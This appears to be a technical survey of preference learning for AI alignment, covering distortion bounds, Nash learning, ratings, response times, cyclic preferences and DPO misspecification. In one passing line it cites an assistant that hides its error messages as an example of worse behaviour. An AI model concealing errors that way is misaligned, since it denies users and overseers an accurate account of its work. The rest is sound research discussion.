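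An explanation that most people would accept has to contain more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A good account of this bias must specify how strong it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour doesn't determine these details, partly because people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and even one person's view can differ between occasions.

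The argument has two weak points. It relies on a conjecture, supported by qualitative reasons, that the right explanation is more complex. The measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, since a language could represent the right explanation with a single symbol. The argument assumes a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as changing a sign take little code.

They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that cannot be learned from observation. People constantly recognise one another's mistakes, and often agree about them, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem in an experiment by setting the rewards themselves, as Knox and colleagues did when they tested choice models on the delivery task, but nobody can set the true utility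 of a chatbot's reply.

### How much average utility a learner can lose

Theorem 3.4 shows that a learner can be wrong, but not how much average utility is lost as a result. The distortion results of Gölz and colleagues measure that loss. A distortion of 1 would mean that a method always finds the best average utility.

In their model, a user picks a perfect outcome over a worthless one 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, and 99.3% of the time when $\beta$ is 5. For one label per user and a long list of outcomes, the lower bound of about $\beta/2$ that applies to every method has the exact form

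$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 1.08 at $\beta = 1$, 2.5 at $\beta = 5$ and 5 at $\beta = 10$. At $\beta = 5$, then, no method can promise more than about 39% of the best achievable average utility, even with unlimited labels.

The proof uses a population whose labels give no information about which outcome has the highest average utility. Suppose that $\beta$ is 5 and that 19.9% of users give one special outcome a utility of 1 and all others 0. The remaining users give the special outcome 0 and all others 0.1. The special outcome has an average utility of 0.199, about 2.5 times the 0.080 of any other. Yet it wins half its comparisons, as does every other outcome, so a learner can only guess which one is special, and with a long list of outcomes it will almost always guess wrong.

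The labels split evenly because the logistic curve flattens. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but members of the minority choose their preferred outcome 99% of the time, compared with 62% for the majority, which is only about four times as far above 50%. Over small utility gaps the curve is almost straight, so win rates closely track average utilities. The bound therefore falls towards 1 as people become less consistent, although the learner then needs more labels to measure the win rates.

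### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback matches this lower bound exactly in the infinite-data limit. It doesn't learn a utility, and its policy may choose at random among several outcomes, so it doesn't produce a ranking.

The proof is short. No permitted policy beats the Nash policy in more than half of comparisons, so it must win at least half of those against the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues enclose the logistic curve between straight lines, which turns this win rate into a statement about averages:

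$$\frac14\,\bar u(\text{Nash}) \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}\;\bar u(\text{best}).$$

Here $\bar u$ is average utility. At $\beta = 5$, the right-hand fraction is about 0.099, and dividing 0.25 by it gives the 2.5. The argument requires only that the best policy is among the permitted opponents, so the guarantee still holds when there is a limit on how far training may move the policy, as long as the best policy is subject to the same limit.

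For standard training without a limit on the policy, the proof has to use the straight lines twice, so the guarantee is the square of the Nash figure, or about 6.4 at $\beta = 5$. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' comparisons, fits the same model. Its top-ranked chatbot could therefore have a much lower average utility than a lower-ranked one.

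Nash learning does not recover the missing information. If people always choose what they prefer, Nash learning picks A in both the mild and the intense world, because A wins 60% of comparisons in each.

### Different outcomes for different groups

A chatbot can give different users different replies. In October 2026, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, by Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, extended Nash learning to users whose accounts reveal which groups they belong to. Groups may overlap, so one person could be a student, a parent and a beginner. Training a separate policy for each combination would split the data into as many as $2^K$ parts for $K$ groups. The paper's algorithm instead keeps one set of probabilities per group, combines those of the user's groups to choose a reply, and updates them from that user's single comparison.

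With enough labels, the distortion bound from Gölz and colleagues holds for every group at once, with each group's distortion measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of labels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, no algorithm can guarantee a better bound.

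The guarantee is much better when a group's members want similar things. Suppose $\beta$ is 5, a group's best shared outcome has an average utility of 0.90, and giving each member their own favourite would raise the average to 0.95. Apart from chance error, the algorithm then achieves at least 0.82, or 91% of the group's best, compared with the 39% guaranteed for any group.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used other ratings to measure average utility. The method's distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, and both figures are far below the worst case.

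Grouping users by preference helps because it removes the need to weigh one person against another. If a developer could tell who prefers A and who prefers B, each user could get the reply that is better for them in both the mild and the intense world. When everyone has to share one outcome, such as a public policy, the strength of people's preferences matters again.

### Ratings

The main reply to this pessimistic view is to collect richer data. Ratings are the most direct way to record how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people report their utilities as scores, and the learner picks the number with the smallest average squared error for each outcome, its estimates converge to average utility, because the mean minimises squared error.

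Suppose that in the intense world, the majority scores A at 4 and B at 3, while the minority scores A at 2 and B at 5. The averages are 3.2 for A and 3.8 for B, so B correctly ranks first. In the mild world, the minority would score A at 4 instead of 2. That would raise A's average to 4.0, and A would correctly rank first.

This works only if a point means the same to everyone, and comparisons were attractive because they avoid that calibration problem. If the majority in the mild world recorded half a point for every true point, A's lead would become $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 1 = -0.1$, and the order would be wrong.

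*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with ratings. One of its methods adds a penalty to the usual Bradley-Terry fit when the learned gap between two replies differs from the rated gap, with a larger penalty when the ratings are more reliable. The paper proves that accurate ratings can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, and that moderate rating errors do not eliminate this benefit. In tests starting from three language models, two of the paper's methods had the highest average win rates.

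However, their analysis assumes that a single utility produced all the labels, so it doesn't address disagreement between people. They also suggest using public datasets in which GPT-4 supplied the ratings. These ratings may be consistent, but they show how strongly people feel only if GPT-4 estimates this correctly.

### Rankings of three or more and repeated labels

Rankings of three or more outcomes can reveal which types of people a population contains, even when comparisons of pairs cannot. Suppose that half of one population ranks three outcomes A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. People in both populations split evenly on every pair, but B comes first for a third of the second population and for no one in the first. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying annotator types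 requires rankings of at least three replies, not just comparisons of pairs.

Knowing the types would help a developer serve each one differently, but it wouldn't show how strongly people of each type feel. People who always choose what they prefer would give the same rankings in the mild and intense worlds, so estimating average utilities also requires an assumption about how the strength of people's preferences affects their mistakes.

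Several labels from the same person can supply that information if the learner knows who gave them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who prefers B by 3 points chooses it more often than someone who prefers it by 1. Gölz and colleagues note that with enough independent labels from each person, the learner could recover everyone's utilities and reach a distortion of 1.

In practice, a person who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it, which adds no information. The learner must also assume that everyone is equally consistent. A person who chooses B 95% of the time may have a utility gap of 3 with $\beta = 1$ or a gap of 1 with $\beta = 3$, because the labels depend only on the product of the gap and $\beta$.

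Extra labels also help little if the learner keeps following majorities. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower bound still holds, with any number of labels per person, for methods that would rarely choose an outcome that loses a majority vote against every other outcome. This result covers both standard training and Nash learning. If the minority in their example is slightly smaller, the special outcome narrowly loses every contest, though its average utility remains far higher. To choose that outcome, a method would have to recognise how strongly its supporters feel and overrule the majority.

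### Response times

Response times can indicate how strong a preference is without extra effort from annotators. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) applies this to one person whose choices vary. The person might feel that A is better by 1 point 60% of the time and that B is better by 3 points the rest of the time. Their choices alone would suggest a preference for A, although B is better on average. Economists usually rule out such cases by assuming that the variation has a particular shape, but the paper proves that response times can make this assumption unnecessary.

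Let $g$ be the momentary lead of A over B. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \int_0^\infty \big[P(g > s) - P(g < -s)\big]\,ds.$$

If stronger preferences always give faster answers, the answers within any time limit are those in which one option's lead exceeded some size $s$. So if A is chosen at least as often as B within every time limit, the bracket is never negative, and A is at least as good as B on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that standard models of choice from economics and psychology produce data that meet their condition.

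We can apply the same test to a population if strength affects everyone's speed equally. In the mild world, all answers take equally long and A leads 60 to 40, so the test correctly ranks A higher. In the intense world, the answers for B arrive first, but A has more answers in total. The test is therefore inconclusive, which is better than a wrong ranking but still doesn't reveal the true order.

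To go further, a learner needs an exact relation between strength and speed. The drift-diffusion model supplies one. If $v$ is the utility gap, and a person decides once the evidence for either option reaches a threshold $b$, the model gives

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{time}] = \frac{b\tanh(bv)}{v}.$$

With $b = 1$, a gap of 1 takes 0.76 units of time on average, and a gap of 3 takes 0.33.

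*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses this model to estimate the strength of the preference behind each answer. With $b = 1$, an answer after 0.2 units counts as about 4 points for the chosen option, one after 0.5 units as 1 point, and one after 1 unit as 0.16 points. The average of these points converges to the average utility gap, even if every annotator is anonymous and gives only one label. The learner can estimate the threshold from how rarely people answer almost instantly. If the model is right, the distortion falls to 1.

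The team tested the method on data from 98 people who had chosen between a smaller payment today and 10 dollars later. They estimated how much weight each person gave to the amount and the delay, averaged these weights across people, and then tried to recover the average from anonymous answers. With 5,000 answers, the response-time method was about 4 degrees away from the right direction, and the Bradley-Terry fit was 6 to 7 degrees away. The improvement was consistent but small, and the average they were trying to recover came from Bradley-Terry fits to each person's choices.

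Response times can also make learning faster when everyone shares one utility. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, show why response times help most when utility gaps are large. With $b = 1$, the better option wins more than 99.7% of comparisons whether the gap is 3 or 4, so labels barely distinguish the two gaps. The average response times, 0.33 and 0.25, are easier to tell apart. They prove that the error from labels alone can grow exponentially with the size of the utilities, but grows only polynomially when response times are included. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times as a sign of preference strength when training reward models.

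A method designed for one shared utility can still fail when people disagree. Sawarni and colleagues use the fact that, with $b = 1$, the utility gap equals the average answer (+1 for A, −1 for B) divided by the average time. If everyone in the intense world followed the drift-diffusion model, the pooled answers would average 0.059 and the pooled times 0.59. Dividing the first by the second would give an estimated lead for A of +0.10, but the true figure is −0.6. The learner has to convert each answer separately before averaging, or know which answers come from similar people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) takes the second approach, using several annotators of the same type to adapt a reward model to people it has not seen.

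Differences in caution can mislead all these methods. A careful person with a threshold of 2 and a gap of 3 takes 0.67 units of time to decide on average, almost as long as a hasty person with a threshold of 1 and a gap of 1. If the minority in the intense world were more careful, the learner would underestimate how much they cared.

Response times are also harder to interpret for text because they include reading time. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the time needed to take in a pair of images as constant, but that for language it may depend on the text. Unless the learner corrects for this, a strong preference between two long replies could look like a weak one. Developers also cannot apply these methods to most existing data, because the standard datasets for training language models do not record response times.

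## The case that there is no single utility behind the labels

Ratings, repeated labels and response times are ways to recover a true order that comparisons leave hidden. The most radical critics doubt that such an order always exists. They think some pairs of outcomes have no correct ranking, so the learner can't rank them wrongly.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose an annotator judges replies on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers whichever reply is better on two of the three.

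| Reply | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a labeler compares outcomes on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picks whichever wins on two of the three. A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. A utility that matched all three choices would need $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, which is impossible, so any set of scores gets at least one pair wrong. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, credit the observation to a 1954 paper by May and apply it to a robot judged on position, speed and stability.

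Suppose an annotator always prefers reply A to B, B to C and C to A. Each reply wins half its comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score. Now suppose the annotator is less reliable, so that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 80% and C beats A 60%. The Borda counts, or average win rates, are 0.65 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.40 for C. The learner ranks A first and C last, although the annotator usually prefers C to A.

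Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each individual's preferences are consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. If one annotator ranks three replies A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This kind of cycle is less damaging to the idea of a true utility than a cycle within one person's preferences, which leaves no utility to average. Each annotator here still has a consistent order, and if their utilities are comparable, the average utility ranks the replies.

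### Tversky's gambles

The classic evidence for cycles in individuals comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, from *a*, a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00, to *e*, an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step from *a* to *e* raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. The card for each gamble gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as a shaded part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the list and the better chance when they were far apart.

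He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each student chose between every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. The majority choices of six students contained cycles, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. The first student chose the bigger prize 75% to 85% of the time between neighbouring options, but chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time.

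A Bradley-Terry fit to that student's choices would rank the gambles *b*, *a*, *e*, *d*, *c*, which contradicts the student's majority choice on seven of the ten pairs. Ranking them by prize contradicts only three, the fewest any ranking could. The fitted scores would also hide how firmly the student chose, because they would differ by only about 0.24 between first and last.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that such data do not prove that anyone's preferences are cyclic. They imagine a professor who always meets a student at the nearest of three places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the order of the places by distance changes. Over many weeks she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, although her preferences are consistent on each day.

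Changing orders can explain only some cycles. If every choice follows some consistent order, the long-run shares must satisfy

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1$$

for any three options. The professor's shares give exactly 1. The less reliable annotator's shares give $0.9 + 0.8 - 0.4 = 1.3$, so no mixture of consistent orders could produce them.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, only one of his eight students failed it by a statistically significant margin. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. One student failed significantly on two of the sets, and nobody else failed on any. But Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to produce cycles and found that cycles could be the most common pattern, even after they considered chance variation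 as an explanation. Cycles in individuals therefore seem possible but uncommon, except in choices designed to provoke them.

The professor's case is still a problem for a learner that doesn't know her teaching schedule. The schedule is a hidden context, so the learner will receive cyclic labels from her even though her preferences were never cyclic.

### Answers made up on the spot

A second argument is that many labels do not reflect a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people often build a preference while answering, from whatever the question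 brings to mind. Some people choose one option over another but rate the second higher. In such cases, adding ratings to comparisons would not reveal the true order, because the two methods produce different orders.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these effects in two public datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies, they examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference, and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to faults in the rating process, such as careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled view.

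All 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, so these proportions do not apply to labels in general. The classification also relied heavily on content. For example, an unstable rating of a greeting counted as a non-attitude because the researchers saw nothing in a greeting to have a preference about.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 annotators' ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. To learn whether inconsistent annotators affect majority verdicts, the team sorted the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected in random groups of that annotator's ratings. The ratio is well below 1 if the annotator rates prompts on a theme similarly, and near 1 if the theme makes no difference.

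The team then simulated votes by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt, with a rating of 50 as the threshold for harmful. Removing the half of annotators with the highest ratios flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the removed annotators did, so the inconsistency did not cancel out.

This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but it doesn't show that the removed annotators lacked preferences. When the team kept the more consistent half of annotators, 17 prompts flipped, compared with 11 when they kept the less consistent half. Some of the effect may therefore come from changing who votes. Careful annotators can also score badly on the ratio. Someone who rates a question about safe doses at 5 and a request for help with a poisoning at 95 will show a lot of variation within one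 theme. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this ratio would produce better reward models.

Both datasets also use scores, which people find harder to keep consistent than comparisons. An annotator might rate the same greeting 10 one time and 100 another, yet still prefer it to an insult every time. The team reports that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which it offers as evidence against the simpler explanation that annotators were not paying attention.

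### Values without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make the philosophical version of the argument by rejecting what they call the "preferentist" approach, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values and the proper target for AI systems. In their view, preferences are "constructed, not basic", because people derive them from reasons and values such as honesty, health or beauty. A preference is a "thin" concept because it records only that one option is better, while these values are "thick" concepts that also describe what is good about it.

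People cannot always weigh different values against one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may not prefer either option, yet also not consider them equally good, which the paper calls a "preferential gap".

No utility can represent a person who has no preference between staying and moving abroad but doesn't find them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher income abroad would make the person prefer moving, but the person may still have no preference. Moving with the extra income must score higher than moving without it, so staying can't have the same score as both. The learned utility will therefore contain a preference that the person doesn't have.

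The traditional defence of utility functions is that people without one can be exploited. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who owns C, would pay a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A and a third to swap A for C. They end up with C again, three pennies poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this need not happen to someone whose preferences are merely incomplete. That person can avoid exploitation by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. This reply does not cover cyclic preferences like those in the example.

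Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept learned utilities for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. They also argue that annotators mostly judge "goodness-of-a-kind", such as how well a reply follows instructions, rather than report what they personally want, so the labels are evidence about a standard. They think AI systems should follow the standards appropriate to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards.

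### Choosing without a score

A system can choose an option without giving each one a score. Defenders of learned utilities therefore can't conclude that a chatbot must rank its options just because it has to send some reply. Colaço Carr and colleagues work with preferences between pairs and look for a policy that no other policy beats on average, as Nash learning does. They prove that, under standard conditions, a computer can find such a policy exactly in time polynomial in the size of the task, even if the task has no end.

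For the annotator whose preferences ran 90%, 80% and 60% around the cycle, this policy picks A 37.5% of the time, B 12.5% and C 50%. The Bradley-Terry fit put C last, yet this policy picks it most often. The annotator has no true order, so neither answer can be wrong about it. The system still has to choose, but that doesn't show that either method has found a true utility.

### Clear differences and close calls

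Another counterargument is that some outcomes are better by any reasonable standard. If we add a fourth reply, D, that scores 0 on accuracy, clarity and brevity, the annotator who counts attributes still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but prefers all three to D. A Bradley-Terry fit would correctly put D last. More generally, a reply that is better than another on every attribute ranks above it, however many cycles the other replies form. This follows from the same Borda argument used to show that a wrong link function does not change the order. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that people plausibly have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better.

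People can also choose inconsistently between similar options and still have a clear order for very different ones. In Tversky's second experiment, 15 students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. He had told them that intellectual ability mattered most. When two applicants were adjacent in intellectual ability, the students chose the less able one 78% of the time, but for the two furthest apart they chose the more able one 43 times out of 45. One student, shown the cycle in his own choices, said he must have made a mistake. When Tversky explained the rule that produces such cycles, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

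A true order of the gambles can exist even when someone's choices among them are cyclic. If the aim is to win as much money as possible in the long run, *e* is the best gamble, worth $1.83 on average, and *a* is the worst, worth $1.46. The first student's majority choices agreed with this order on the three pairs that were furthest apart and went against it on the other seven. By that standard, the student's cycle is a set of errors about small differences. But the standard did not come from the student's choices, and many questions about values have no such agreed standard.

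The evidence on harm ratings is mixed. On four pairs of PluriHarms prompts where one prompt seemed plainly more harmful, annotators reversed the order by more than 15 points in only 7.9% of cases, though a single researcher decided which prompt was worse. On three pairs that differed only in wording, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The order of two equivalent prompts doesn't matter, but a swing that large could also make one of them rank below a much milder prompt.

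### Where a ranking can still be wrong

If the sceptical view is correct, a learned utility can mis-rank only pairs of outcomes that have a true order, but it can still mis-rank those. The assistant that hides its error messages is worse than one that shows them, whether or not annotators have stable preferences about logs. If the standards of a good assistant replace preferences as the learner's target, the labels still come from people who may misjudge whether a reply meets those standards.

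A learned utility cannot mis-rank two options in a preferential gap, but it can rank one higher without justification. A system trained on it might steer many people towards the same career or way of life before they have formed a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving options several scores, or a range of scores, so that a system can recognise a hard choice and leave it to the user.

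The damage from made-up answers depends on how people make them up. If the same share of answers on every pair is effectively random, the true order survives in the infinite-data limit. If annotators instead respond to wording or layout, the learned utility can include that influence as if it were a difference in quality, as happened with the longer reply.

Developers can detect some of this by showing annotators the same item twice and letting them answer "unsure". Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would cost $250. But repeats would not expose an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

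## Do the choice of pairs and the form of the learned utility matter?

The developer can also cause a wrong ranking through the choice of which pairs annotators see and what form the learned utility can take. If annotators compare every pair equally often and each outcome can have any score, the learned utility ranks outcomes by Borda count, and many labelling errors leave that ranking unchanged. Real projects rarely meet either condition, because annotators see a small, uneven sample of pairs and a reward model computes its scores from features of the text.

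### How often each pair appears

A Bradley-Terry fit weights its error on each pair by how often annotators compare that pair. The weights don't matter if the comparisons link all the outcomes and some set of utilities reproduces every win share. If no set of utilities does, the fit will have errors on some pairs, and the larger errors will be on the pairs that annotators rarely compare.

This can change the order with the careless annotators, who pick the better outcome 60% of the time whatever the gap. If the true order of four outcomes, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, and these annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D, the fit places the better outcome in each pair 0.41 above the other. A is then 0.41 above D, but B is 0.81 above D, because its lead over C is added to C's lead over D. The learner therefore ranks B above A, although the annotators would pick A over B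 60% of the time if asked. The model fits all three pairs perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

Even with unlimited labels, the learned utility ranks B above A unless annotators compare A with B at least about a third as often as they compare each of the other three pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that, with more data, a learner converges on the best-fitting utility even when that utility doesn't match the real preferences. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no utility could reproduce them, but kept the best-fitting utility the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learner approached that utility in both cases. The average error in its predicted win shares fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the original preferences, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the altered ones.

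### Pairs with a built-in winner

Developers can also create pairs by taking the winner from one source and the loser from another, such as a strong and a weak language model. If the two replies to a prompt are drawn independently, the Bradley-Terry model fits the resulting labels exactly. Pukdee and colleagues show that the learned utility is then

$$\hat u(y) = \log \frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the winning and losing sources produce reply $y$. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a matching formula for direct preference optimization.

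This utility measures how typical a reply is of the winning source, which may have little to do with its quality. Suppose a short, correct answer makes up 5% of the strong model's replies and 10% of the weak model's, because the strong model usually writes at length. A long answer with a mistake makes up 8% of the strong model's replies and 2% of the weak model's. The learned utilities are −0.69 for the correct answer and 1.39 for the mistaken one.

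A different problem is that direct preference optimization has no direct signal to make a good reply more likely if it never appears in a comparison, as Pan and colleagues point out. A language model uses the same parameters for every reply, so training on other replies can still change the missing reply's probability, but the labels don't ensure that it rises.

### A policy with one adjustable number

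Uneven comparisons can reverse the order even when annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three replies: a fair one with a true utility of 1, a good one with 2 and a bad one with 0. The policy has a single adjustable number, $\theta$, and chooses the replies with probabilities proportional to

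$$e^{\theta}\ \text{(fair)}, \qquad e^{-\theta}\ \text{(good)}, \qquad 1\ \text{(bad)}.$$

It starts at $\theta = 0$, where each reply is equally likely and the average true utility is 1.

Direct preference optimization scores a reply by the change in its log-probability. With a scale factor of 1, the scores here are $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0, up to an added constant. No value of $\theta$ makes the gaps between these scores match the true gaps, so the policy's form makes the learner misspecified even though its choice model is right.

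Now suppose 50 of 60 comparisons are between the fair and the bad reply, with five for each of the other pairs. The fair reply beats the bad one 73% of the time, and the model can reflect this only by raising $\theta$, which also lowers the score of the good reply. The fitted value is $\theta = 0.40$. The model then predicts that the fair reply beats the good one 69% of the time (the true figure is 27%) and that the bad reply beats the good one 60% of the time (the true figure is 12%). These errors are large, but they affect only ten comparisons. With five comparisons for each of the other pairs, 19 between the fair and the bad reply are enough to push $\theta$ in the wrong direction.

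| Training | Fair | Good | Bad | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Direct preference optimization, 50 of 60 comparisons fair against bad | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.895 |
| Direct preference optimization, ten comparisons per pair | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, 50 of 60 comparisons fair against bad | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.20 |

The uneven comparisons make the best reply the least likely and leave the policy worse than before training. A separate reward model with free scores would have recovered the true gaps from either set of labels, and reinforcement learning would then have lowered $\theta$.

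Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which gives each reply an extra number that helps explain the labels but is not part of the policy. The extra numbers must not change the direction in which reinforcement learning would first move the policy, so in the example the fair and good replies share the same extra number. The learner can then match the true gaps between scores exactly by setting $\theta = -0.5$ and making the shared number 1.5 higher than the bad reply's. Every predicted win share is now correct, so it no longer matters how often annotators compare each pair.

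The repair is only partial. Gopalan and colleagues describe the resulting order as correct, but the policy still chooses the bad reply more often than the fair one. No value of $\theta$ could rank all three replies correctly, because the bad reply always ranks in the middle. Their general guarantee also applies only when training keeps the policy close to its starting point.

The team tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and it did better than direct preference optimization in all 12 comparisons. For example, Llama 3.1-8B initially answered 25% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27% correctly with direct preference optimization and 39% with AuxDPO. The team did not measure whether uneven comparisons had reversed any preferences, so the results are stronger evidence that AuxDPO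 is useful than that it works for the reason given.

### A unanimous preference reversed

A separate reward model can have the same problem if its form is too simple. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study utilities that are weighted sums of an outcome's features. They prove that fitting such a utility can place B above A even if every annotator prefers A to B, compares every pair and has a utility of this form. The result covers the Bradley-Terry fit and a broad class of alternatives, so changing the link function would not remove the problem.

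Their proof uses six outcomes, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four are enough. The example below follows their pattern. Two thirds of the annotators always choose the more helpful reply, and the other third always choose the safer one. Everyone therefore prefers A to B.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Learned utility |
|---|---|---|---|
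| A | 11 | 91 | −0.32 |
| B | 10 | 90 | −0.28 |
| C | 20 | 70 | 0.05 |
| D | 90 | 0 | 0.55 |

The learned utility places A last because it subtracts about 0.019 for each point of helpfulness and 0.026 for each point of safety. These weights fit the labels best, though they look absurd. C beats B in two thirds of the labels, and D beats C in the same share. A positive weight on helpfulness large enough to account for C's win, with ten more points than B, would imply that D, with 70 more points than C, almost always beats C. Negative weights avoid this. They put C ahead of B because C's two scores add up to less, and D only moderately ahead of C because the penalty for D's extra helpfulness nearly cancels the benefit of its lower safety.

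The unanimous labels have little influence because A and B are so similar. The model gives A a 49% chance of beating B, and any weights of a similar size would give a figure close to 50%. The feature vectors of D and B are 85 times as far apart as those of A and B, so changing the weights has a much larger effect on the predictions for D. If each reply could have its own score, an outcome unanimously preferred to another would always rank above it, so A would rank above B.

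Ranking two nearly identical replies in the wrong order does little harm. Applying the learned weights to new replies does more, because a reply with 100 points on both qualities then scores 4.4 lower than one with zero on both.

Ge and colleagues propose a version of the Copeland rule that avoids the reversal by allowing only rankings that some weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Applying the rule requires knowing which preferences are unanimous, and few will be when there are many annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore think unanimity matters more when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, replace the annotators.

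They also prove that a fitted weighted sum respects unanimous preferences if the differences between paired outcomes all have the same length and point in all directions equally often. Developers can easily rescale the differences to the same length, and in the example above this puts A back above B. Rescaling isn't enough in general, though, and covering all directions evenly may require new comparisons. Perfectly even coverage still doesn't ensure that the fit follows every majority.

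### High accuracy and poor behaviour

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out pairs, which are labelled comparisons not used in training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how misleading the result can be. Their simulated robots had to reach a target, feed a patient or scratch an itch. For each task, they recorded 324 runs of a skilled policy, replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. A program labelled all 52,326 pairs of runs by their true utility. They tested the reward models on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs.

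| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success after training on the learned utility | Success after training on the true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned utility gave the failing robot a higher score than the successful one, so poor training of the robots does not explain the failures. In the reaching task, for example, the failing robot scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, while their true utilities were −42.7 and −5.6.

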